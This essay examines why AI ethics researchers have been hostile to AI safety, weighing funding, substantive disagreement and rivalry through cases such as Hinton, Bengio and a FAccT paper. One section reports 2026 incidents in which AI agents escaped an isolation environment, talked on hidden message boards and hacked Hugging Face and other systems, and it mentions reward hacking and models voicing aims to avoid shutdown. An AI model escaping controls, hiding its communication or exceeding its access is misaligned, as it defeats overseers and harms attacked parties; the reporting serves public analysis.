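Some safety researchers at universities were also funded by philanthropists. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford both took large grants from Open Philanthropy, which also funded independent groups. When the Future of Life Institute distributed Elon Musk's gift in 2015, Russell, Bostrom and MIRI all received some of it. Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal got an Open Philanthropy grant for safety research in 2017.

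A university post didn't guarantee respect either. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who works on extinction risk, told Transformer that until recently most academics had written off the people who worry about it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the internals of language models at Harvard, compared this attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Both were describing academics in general, so some of the coolness towards AI safety was unrelated to AI ethics. Krueger blamed part of it on LessWrong, where established researchers saw a lot of confidence and little knowledge.

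The table compares six prominent people. The last column gives examples of how AI ethics researchers responded, not a full count.

| Researcher | Post | Main sources of money | Claim about AI | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley professor | University, Open Philanthropy | Machines with badly chosen goals could escape control | Critics rejected the pause letter he signed; FAccT accepted work from his centre |
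| Yoshua Bengio | Montreal professor | University and public funds, some donors | Present and future dangers are both very serious | Gebru mocked his support for the pause letter |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Toronto professor, ten years at Google | Google, sale of a company | Machines may outsmart people and take over | Whittaker, Mitchell and Gebru attacked his silence at Google |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy and other donors | AI poses a risk of extinction | Gebru criticised the sponsor of a workshop he helped organise |
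| Nick Bostrom | Oxford professor until 2024 | James Martin, Musk, Open Philanthropy | Superintelligence could end humanity | Gebru and Torres traced his ideas to eugenics |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI, no university post | Thiel, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, cryptocurrency investors | Superintelligence would probably kill everyone | Torres called his reasoning cold; Gebru and Torres put him in the same tradition as Bostrom |

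### Hinton's remark about Gebru

Few scientists have more standing than Hinton, who has won a Nobel Prize. In 2012 he and two students built a neural network that could recognise objects in pictures. Google bought their company for $44 million and employed him for ten years (Fortune, 2024). He left in the spring of 2023 and began giving interviews about the dangers of AI.

In an interview with CNN (2023) on 2 May, Jake Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had done more to support earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton said that their concerns were rather different from his own and that it is easier to speak out after leaving a company. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

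Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired less than three months after Gebru left, replied the next day. She said in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) that she was upset Hinton hadn't spoken up during his decade in a position of power. She called it a privilege to be able to jump past discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women, and said, "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off."

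Meredith Whittaker was harsher, calling Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organised Google workers against a contract for military drone software, and left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, while Google says she chose to go. She said she had never seen Hinton at a rally, and that he hadn't offered support when Google hired a firm to fight the organisers. In her view, people who stay silent while a company punishes their colleagues are endorsing the punishment. She also said the public had ignored women, particularly Black women, who raised concerns early, but believed the same technology was dangerous when they heard it "from the father".

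Whittaker then imagined what Hinton had meant by his remark: "Those aren't existential to me. I have millions of dollars". Still speaking as Hinton, she added that he had invested in many AI start-ups and that only a science-fiction future in which men like him lost their power could threaten him. She agreed that speaking out is easier after leaving, but thought it less effective than staying and refusing to work, because a company can't build anything if enough of its workers refuse together.

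Hinton and Whittaker disagreed partly because they meant different things by "existential". Hinton was ranking threats to humanity as a whole, and by that measure extinction is worse than discrimination almost by definition. Whittaker was thinking of threats to particular people's lives and livelihoods, as was the Rolling Stone India reporter who wrote that racism and sexism are existential concerns too. The setting made Hinton's remark worse, because Tapper had asked him about loyalty to a colleague and he answered by ranking the risks she had raised below his own.

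Whittaker and Hinton also disagreed about the risk itself. Whittaker saw no evidence that large models had a "spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people can unplug the servers. Hinton's argument on CNN, which didn't depend on consciousness, was that a system much cleverer than people would be very good at manipulating them. The following day he told a conference that machines which can't pull levers "can certainly get us to pull levers". That could answer the point about unplugging, but in May 2023 he couldn't name a system that had manipulated people in this way.

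Whittaker did bring up money in her criticism, but it was Hinton's own, and she linked it to the AI business, not to philanthropy. Hinton had invested in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told O'Brien that fears of extinction were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Gomez thought warnings like Hinton's were harmful nonsense, so the investment is unlikely to explain why Hinton made them. But Hinton also told CNN that technology companies were the most likely to work out how to keep AI under control, which would have seemed in character to anyone who already thought of him as a Google man.

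Mitchell, Whittaker and Gebru all complain that Hinton did nothing for colleagues who had taken risks. Donor funding can't explain this complaint. If he had defended Gebru in 2020, he would probably have been received much better in 2023, even with the same views about machines taking over.

### Bengio, Hinton's closest comparison

Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun of Meta. Bengio told O'Brien that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but he was the only one of the three who had never taken a job with a large technology company. He had also warned for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. If independence from industry earns goodwill, Bengio should have received more than Hinton.

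He was probably criticised less harshly. Gebru's dismissive complaints about the pause letter and his talk with Max Tegmark concern his judgement and the people he associated with. In these complaints, she doesn't accuse him of abandoning colleagues or protecting a fortune.

This difference is hard to attribute to Bengio's independence, because he and Hinton also differ in other ways. Bengio hadn't worked alongside Gebru at Google, and he had a record of taking bias seriously. He also described himself as more optimistic than Hinton and thought that simply saying "We're doomed" wouldn't help. Any of these could have softened the response to him.

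Gebru's comment about Tegmark also shows how broadly critics can apply the patronage explanation. Tegmark runs a donor-funded institute, so on Gebru's account its donors influenced Bengio through a conversation. She may be right, but if talking to someone with rich backers is enough to compromise a professor, hardly anyone who worries about extinction could count as independent. Comparing university-based researchers with those funded by philanthropists could then never produce evidence against the explanation. Bengio's later career doesn't help settle the question, because in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit research group whose backers include Jaan Tallinn.

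### Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Russell

Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a useful comparison because they had similar beliefs and overlapping donors but opposite academic standing. Bostrom was an Oxford professor with a long list of publications, and Yudkowsky never went to university. Gebru and Torres treated them as members of the same ideological group. If either was criticized more harshly, it was Bostrom, whose academic work on "dysgenic pressures" and racist email from 1996 gave critics more material. His position at Oxford evidently didn't protect him. The comparison can't show whether funding affected how researchers were received, since both men had rich patrons.

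Gebru did object directly to the money behind some of Hendrycks's work. He has a doctorate from Berkeley and runs a donor-funded non-profit, and in 2022 he helped organise a NeurIPS workshop whose FTX sponsorship she singled out in *Wired*. Hendrycks himself evidently thinks that patrons can distort research, even though he also thinks that AI could cause extinction. He has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and Transformer reports that he attributes it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

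Russell is the hardest of the six to classify. He signed the pause letter, which Gebru, Mitchell and their two co-authors rejected without making an exception for signatories with university posts. In their statement, they also expressed distrust of academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money, so they didn't regard an academic post as proof of independence. The reception of a paper that people from Russell's centre helped to write is better evidence about his circle.

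### A safety paper at an ethics conference

In 2023 FAccT accepted a paper about machines that slip out of human control. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid the question of whether a program really is an agent and treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four characteristics that increase it:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how;
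- directness of impact: it acts on the world without a person approving each step;
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable target;
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

A search engine scores low, because a person still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write up the results. A program that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review scores higher.

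Chan and colleagues start with harms that ethics researchers already studied. A single algorithm for setting rents may have pushed up housing costs across the United States, and a social media feed designed to hold people's attention for months could do so better by changing what they want. Chan and colleagues then warn that people might hand so many decisions to machines that nobody could understand or reverse them, or that the machines might concentrate power in a "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and professors.

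The classic safety arguments come last. One is reward hacking, as when a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles forever because that scored more points than finishing the race. Another is that money and influence are useful for almost any goal, so a system might seek them without being asked. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training made language models more likely to express such aims, including avoiding shutdown. They add that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

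Chan and colleagues also answer objections that AI ethics researchers would be likely to raise. Some critics argue that calling a program an agent hides the people who built it. Chan and colleagues share this worry but argue that if we assume machines can't have agency, we won't notice when we are giving up our own. They insist that responsibility stays with people. Deborah Raji and others argued in 2022 that AI systems often don't work. These failures might discourage companies from deploying more agentic systems, but Chan and colleagues reply that hype and investment lead companies to deploy faulty systems anyway.

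Several things could have made the paper acceptable. Its claims are modest. Chan and colleagues say they are not predicting that far more agentic systems will arrive soon, and neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions extinction. The paper uses the vocabulary of AI ethics, referring often to marginalised communities and concentrated power. Many of its remedies, including audits and standard documentation, also belong to AI ethics, although it suggests limits on computing power too, an idea popular in AI safety.

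The co-authors are a less likely explanation. All 22 gave a university or an academic research institute as their affiliation, but many came from the safety side. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), a notice from Russell's centre, CHAI, with the same title as the paper, lists one CHAI researcher and three former interns among the co-authors. Krueger was one of the three people who most shaped the project, and his profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes his work as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI.

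AI safety's usual donors also helped to pay for this research, which an ethics conference was willing to publish. Chan acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures, and another author acknowledged funding from Longview Philanthropy. Others had scholarships or public research money.

However, FAccT's reviewers judge papers without seeing the authors' names, and authors normally leave acknowledgements out of an anonymous submission, so the reviewers probably didn't know who had paid for the work. Their decision shows that ethics researchers will accept arguments about loss of control framed this way, but it doesn't show that they would have been as welcoming if they had known about the donors.

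### Raji and Dobbe revise a safety agenda

AI ethics researchers have also taken up a safety agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), knowing who wrote it. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues, several of them at Google or OpenAI, wrote the paper about accidents in ordinary machine learning. They chose problems that researchers could start testing at once and thought it unnecessary to bring in superintelligence.

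In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the five problems against real failures. They wrote this short workshop paper around 2020, when both worked at AI Now, and posted it online later. They concluded that the safety vocabulary captures a range of real problems but puts too much weight on the developer's control of the machine and too little on the organisations and people around it.

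The first problem was safe exploration, or how a system can learn without doing damage. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while the operator was looking at a phone. Uber had a way for managers to review operators' behaviour but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A safety researcher might instead call the crash a failure of supervision, and design a system that copes when nobody is watching. In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the car but had come to rely on it too much.

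Raji and Dobbe argued that harmful side effects are sometimes known in advance and fall on people with less power than the company. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and stopped only when the law gave customers a way to sue. Building a model can also harm people before anyone uses it, such as the badly paid workers who label its data.

Their example for oversight was a cancer adviser that IBM built with a Texas hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. It couldn't adapt when regulators approved a new drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on a patient.

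This kind of criticism improves a research agenda. Raji and Dobbe asked for real cases, attention to engineering practice, and a say for the people affected, and didn't discuss who funded the 2016 paper. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) continues their approach. It draws lessons for AI from past disasters, and recommends senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who are relentlessly critical.

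Raji was also the lead author of the 2022 paper on AI that doesn't work, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite as an example of radical confrontation. Her opinion of the donors probably doesn't explain why the two papers differ. The 2016 agenda was about accidents she could investigate, while the 2022 paper criticized people who assumed AI was capable enough to escape control.

### What the comparison suggests

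How safety researchers were received seems to depend more on what they claimed, and how, than on who paid them. Those who warned the public about extinction faced criticism whether their money came from donors, Google or a university. Those who presented loss of control as an extension of harms already under way got a hearing at an ethics conference, even when donors funded them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's findings are consistent with this. Among the papers that engage most with the other field, debate about catastrophe and how to frame it appears in 26 of the 59 that try to bridge the fields and 14 of the 32 that are confrontational, or 44% of each, so the subject of catastrophe alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

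Hinton's case shows that a safety advocate can meet hostility without funding from any of AI safety's donors. Money from those donors probably isn't enough to exclude a paper from AI ethics. The idea that Bengio's independence earned him a milder response is only conjecture.

This comparison rests on a handful of cases chosen because they are famous, and fame itself attracts criticism. The harsh responses also come mostly from interviews and social media, where people speak more sharply than they do in reviews, while the friendly ones come from published papers. Nobody outside FAccT knows how many safety papers it has rejected.

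Researchers' funding is also hard to separate from their claims, because donors who feared extinction looked for people who shared that fear and made them better known. If patronage hurt AI safety's reception by amplifying the most alarming claims, comparing researchers who make the same claims would hide that effect. An experiment could separate the influence of funding from that of claims by giving AI ethics researchers the same safety paper, with a randomly assigned funder named on each copy, and asking what they think of it.

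## Does funding or substantive disagreement better explain the hostility?

Substantive disagreement probably explains more of the hostility than funding does. AI ethics and AI safety researchers would have disagreed about several large questions even if no billionaire had funded either field. But funding helps explain why that disagreement sometimes turned into contempt. The timing of the worst quarrels best fits a third explanation, which is that the two fields were competing for money, press coverage and access to officials.

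### What they would still disagree about

Many AI ethics researchers doubt that AGI is a coherent idea, let alone a near prospect. Their best argument is that nobody can specify what an all-purpose machine should do, so nobody can test whether one exists or is safe. A related objection is that extinction would require several uncertain steps. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique by a management scholar in Tunis, disputes three of them: AI rapidly improves itself, the result far surpasses human intelligence, and its goals turn out to be lethal. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the chance of all three would be 12.5%, much lower than the near-certainty of some recent warnings.

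Safety researchers can accept that calculation and draw the opposite conclusion, because a one-in-eight chance of extinction would be an emergency. They also don't need the term AGI, since their argument requires only a system that is better than people at gaining power. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026).

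The two fields also disagree about how much evidence is needed before acting on a possible harm. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, defends the view that a very grave risk deserves attention even when the evidence for it is thin. Simple arithmetic supports this view. A $1 billion precaution against a $10 trillion disaster is worth buying if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in 10,000. Nobody could observe such a small change, so people who wait for proof may act too late.

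Ethics researchers can answer that this arithmetic will justify almost any expense if the imagined loss is large enough, as it always is with the 10⁵⁸ future people in some longtermist estimates. They can add that passing laws about a risk should require stronger grounds than investigating it, and that someone still has to show that the precaution works. The fields are closer on what tests of existing systems can establish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked in more detail at the 163 papers that engage with the other field or combine the two fields' ideas, and about three-quarters of those from each field discuss what evidence a safety claim needs.

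The two groups also disagree about what is owed to future and present people. Longtermists argue that people matter equally whenever they live. Many safety researchers don't need this argument, because they expect a catastrophe soon enough to kill people alive now. Ethics researchers argue that existing people have claims that merely possible people lack, especially against companies that are already harming them. Roytburg and Miller call the result of ignoring those claims "deferred justice", because fair treatment has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

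Gebru had a version of this argument with Elon Musk in 2015, which she recalls in Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026). She asked him whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill everyone, whereas AI could. Musk was ranking any disaster that leaves survivors below extinction, however many people it kills. Someone could reject that ranking without knowing anything about his donations.

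The two fields also disagree about remedies. Ethics researchers often see harm as a result of who owns and uses a system, and a technical fix leaves the same company in charge, so they want liability, labour rights and sometimes a ban. The best reply from safety researchers is that neither law nor public ownership can make a machine controllable if nobody knows how to control it. But safety researchers also want remedies that aren't technical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, among papers that try to bridge the fields, 13 of 38 from safety discussed public oversight with real powers, compared with one of 21 from ethics. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers also discussed it. These numbers are small, and a language model classified the papers without an independent human check.

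Freely downloadable models divide the two groups for similar reasons. Many safety researchers favour some restrictions because anyone can misuse such a model and its maker can't recall it. For many ethics researchers, the greater danger is that a few companies will decide who gets to use AI.

Finally, the two groups disagree about who may define the problem. Ethics researchers argue that the people a system harms know things its designers don't, and have a right to be heard. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. A developer who defined the problem as toxic speech alone would count such a method as a success. Safety researchers can reply that extinction would affect everyone, and that consulting the public won't reveal whether a model is hiding its aims. Even so, almost none of the safety papers in the study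 use research methods that involve the people affected.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction takes resources away from present harms. This turns these disagreements into a grievance, because it implies that safety researchers are doing damage as well as being wrong.

The best experimental study on the subject tests only whether talk of existential risk draws public attention away from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with opening text about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT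 had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious the outcomes would be.

The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed some of these ratings. A dash means that the experiment didn't include the measure.

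| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

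The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, but didn't consistently reduce their worry about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Only the fall of 0.42 in May favours the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few would probably have passed the usual test by chance. After they corrected for this, the result had a p-value of 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The June experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement rather than one, found a small rise. The fall in May was therefore probably due to chance.

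Hoes and Gilardi conclude that warnings about existential risk don't distract from immediate harms. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that talk of long-term risk doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. But their experiments can't show where grants or regulation go. Participants can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. Participants also reacted to five headlines, while critics are worried about years of coverage.

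The argument that AI safety took resources from AI ethics is weakest for philanthropic money. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had not funded AI safety, they would probably have given more to global health or another EA cause, not to the groups that present papers at FAccT. Foundations also announced $500 million for Humanity AI in 2025, after the risk of extinction from AI had become front-page news. The argument is more plausible for officials' time, which is harder to expand, but nobody has measured how much of that time AI ethics lost.

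Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on it have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

### Competition for money, press and policy access

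People can compete for influence even when they agree about the facts. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to the summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators for help with AI legislation, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers. Other fellows worked in the departments of defence, homeland security and state.

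The Horizon Institute, an EA-linked non-profit, places fellows in government. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. The law lets non-profits pay the fellows' salaries, but Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that its programme doesn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

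It is well established that the money bought access. Any claim that the fellows displaced rules on discrimination or surveillance is conjecture, because critics haven't identified a bill that failed because of them. The fellows were also a small part of the industry-linked influence on Congress. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

Rivalry was just as visible in Britain, where the government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, AI Now and trade union federations from Britain and the United States, signed a protest letter to the prime minister, which the TUC published. They called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They objected to its focus on "remote"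 existential risks and wanted it to deal with police surveillance and "being fired from your job by algorithm".

The letter's signatories complained about corporations, not philanthropists or EA, and asked for an "equal seat at the table". They did not reject all concern about the future, since they wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They would have complained about much the same thing if AI safety had had little money and the government had still invited mostly technology executives. But they also disagreed about which risks were urgent, so the letter also supports substantive disagreement as an explanation.

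Competition also helps explain why hostility grew in 2023. Gebru could ignore people who feared AGI while she considered them a fringe, but by then ministers and senators were asking for their advice. Donors made this competition less equal, but they probably didn't create it, because Hinton and Bengio would have attracted attention anyway.

### Did the 2026 incidents change critics' minds?

In 2026 AI agents entered real computer systems without permission, the hardest test so far of the charge that loss of control is speculative. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a hidden board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. OpenAI's agents also broke into parts of its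 own infrastructure and used an obscure German wiki as another message board. Futrelle reports that Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies and Meta's had hacked one.

According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her judgement is informed but hard to check, because the investigators had only limited records from OpenAI and some of the agents' activity had left no record.

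Gebru, the best-known critic, evidently did not change her mind. In October 2026 she complained that technology leaders were presenting "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent, and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said they wanted to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. In November she told Duran that the talk of apocalypse was "the same old, same old, basically, with more money", and that "magical machine gods don't exist". She was discussing the industry's claims in general, so we can't tell from these remarks how she explains the hack.

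Other sceptics blamed carelessness at OpenAI, an explanation that many ethics researchers would find familiar. Olson objected to a popular account that described the agents as a civilisation whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves (*Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, 2026). She argued that such language hides the company's responsibility, since OpenAI had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, made a similar complaint about the language but accepted that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" (quoted in Marcus, *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, 2026). Researchers told Constantin that the attack was noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable (*OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The journalist Eoin Higgins went further and denied that the agents were "hacking" at all, because OpenAI had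 not restricted them properly (*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, 2026).

Carelessness and loss of control are compatible explanations. Olson prefers OpenAI's less dramatic account, that the agents were reward hacking and extremely persistent. But the 2016 safety agenda listed reward hacking as one of its five problems, and safety researchers never claimed that a machine needs feelings to be dangerous. The incidents show that agents can pursue a goal nobody intended and get past the controls around them, but not that AI will rapidly improve itself or become far more intelligent than people. A critic can therefore accept everything in the reports and still think extinction very unlikely.

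Clément Delangue, who runs the company that the agents attacked, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He has a commercial interest in that view because his company distributes open models. Futrelle drew the opposite lesson in *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine, arguing that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. His article shows that someone can distrust the companies and still believe the warning. Neither man is an AI ethics researcher, and nobody has published a survey of that field since the incidents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection of papers stops in July 2025, a year too early to show any change.

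### What each explanation predicts

If patronage caused the hostility, critics should have been kinder to professors who didn't need AI safety's donors, and just as suspicious of rich sponsors in their own field. They should also have become less hostile when powerful investors began opposing AI safety, as Marc Andreessen did in 2023 and David Sacks and Peter Thiel did by 2025.

If the hostility instead comes from substantive disagreement, critics should object to the same claims whoever paid for them, and object more as those claims become more prominent. Investors' attitudes would make no difference, but new evidence should change some minds. How ethics researchers treat their own sponsors would not be evidence for or against this explanation.

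If the hostility comes from rivalry for influence, the rivals should quarrel most when there is the most influence to gain. They should attack famous opponents regardless of who funds them, criticize their own funders less, and stay hostile for as long as the other side has officials' attention.

| Test | Patronage | Substance | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Partly fits: critics cited donors by 2016, but Gebru's dislike of EA was older | Fits: doubts came early and grew with the claims | Fits the peak in 2023 best |
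| University researchers | Poor fit: Hinton met harsh criticism without donors' money | Fits: responses followed the claims | Fits: fame attracted criticism |
| Ethics researchers' own funding | Fits: they criticised their own sponsors | No prediction | Poor fit: the same criticism |
| After investors attacked AI safety | Poor fit: no visible softening | Fits | Fits |
| After the 2026 incidents | Fits: distrust continued | Unclear: Gebru was unmoved, others unknown | Fits: the contest continued |

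These scores are judgements about a few well-known people, and the evidence was already public when the predictions were made. AI safety also kept many rich patrons and gained potential new ones at Anthropic, which weakens the investor test. In November 2026, Gebru still named Thiel, alongside Musk and Jaan Tallinn, as a billionaire who fears AI, although Thiel had publicly turned against the movement. This suggests that critics may not distinguish between AI safety's present and former backers. If so, a quarrel between those backers would have little effect on Gebru's opinion.

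Rivalry fits the hostility well, partly because it could fit hostility toward almost any famous target. It also can't explain why ethics researchers criticised sponsors who were helping them. Substantive disagreement is the more plausible explanation for why they rejected AI safety's arguments in the first place.

### How the causes work together

Funding can be fair evidence about a person's motives without being evidence that their claim is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and then an expert warns about it. If the expert would give that warning 80% of the time when the system is dangerous and 20% of the time when it isn't, the reader should raise the estimate to about 17%.

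If the reader believes that the expert would give the warning 80% of the time in either case, because the expert's funder wants alarming results, then the warning isn't evidence and the estimate should stay at 5%. It shouldn't fall below 5%, because the warning isn't evidence against the danger either. To reach 17%, the reader would need strong enough evidence from a source that the funder can't influence, such as an experiment that anyone can repeat.

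Distrust leads critics to demand more proof. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, so a critic who already suspects Coefficient will discount METR's account of the Hugging Face attack more than a neutral reader would. That is reasonable for Cotra's impression of how close the agents came to a takeover, but much less reasonable for the basic facts, because OpenAI published many of them itself despite having strong reason to play them down.

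Disagreement also makes funding look more suspicious. People who find a claim absurd need to account for why intelligent people believe it, and money is an obvious explanation. So a critic who mentions billionaires may have come to doubt the claims because of the funding, or may have looked into the funding because they already doubted the claims.

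## When have the two communities worked together?

AI ethics and AI safety groups have cooperated best when both wanted to restrain AI companies. Funding from a neutral source was neither necessary for cooperation nor enough to produce it. Comparing the attempts at cooperation provides useful evidence about the hostility, because the organisers had different funders, invited different people and expected different levels of agreement.

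### Shared institutions, 2015 to 2018

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge is the best example of a neutral funder connecting the two communities. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that grew out of William Lever's soap fortune, awarded it £10 million over ten years. The idea came from the safety side, and the university developed the proposal with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the philosopher Huw Price and the machine-learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani would lead CFI. Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College and Stuart Russell at Berkeley headed the partner groups. None of these five leaders was known for research on discrimination.

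CFI nevertheless studied much more than catastrophe. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, describes ten projects, including work on aligning AI with human values, making machine learning fair and understandable, and protecting democracy. In 2020 its executive director, Stephen Cave, and his colleague Kanta Dihal published "The Whiteness of AI", which examines why films and stock pictures usually portray intelligent machines as white. So a centre planned at an institute for existential risk produced AI ethics research. Its funding from a neutral source did not obviously improve the reputations of Bostrom and Russell, although both also took money from AI safety's donors.

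The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded, attracted a wider range of organisations. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists board members from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Partnership on AI's *European Steering Committee* lists the Future of Life Institute alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and Eticas, which audits algorithms. Joining a committee shows only that people are willing to meet, however. The partnership's most useful product for both communities may be the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms caused by real systems, which it launched in 2020.

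Two professional societies have run the AIES conference since 2018, without depending on a rich founder or a company. AIES's *Steering Committee* (2023) includes Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, and Vincent Conitzer and Gillian Hadfield, who have both written about alignment. In practice, the conference became mainly an ethics venue, and its 833 papers make up almost half of the ethics collection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied.

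Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalised coexistence" for groups that share conferences and committees but talk past one another. They see some value in it, since it lets people form a broad coalition without first settling deep disputes. They also warn that participants may invoke the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own work.

### Three proposals for cooperation

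Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made one of the first well-known proposals for cooperation in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake because the problems are connected. Today's laws and habits will shape how people govern more powerful systems, and some techniques, such as those for understanding a model's decisions, may serve both camps. For example, a regulator that learns to audit hiring software now will have trained staff and legal powers if it later has to inspect a more dangerous system.

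Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone took the idea further at AIES in 2020, pointing out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects will arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. Neither label would fit a researcher who studies today's systems because of what they could do to democracy over fifty years.

This approach works only if the problems are continuous. A safety researcher who expects a sudden jump in ability may doubt that auditing hiring software teaches anyone much about a machine that hides its aims. An ethics researcher may resent the suggestion that addressing present discrimination is useful practice for a later emergency.

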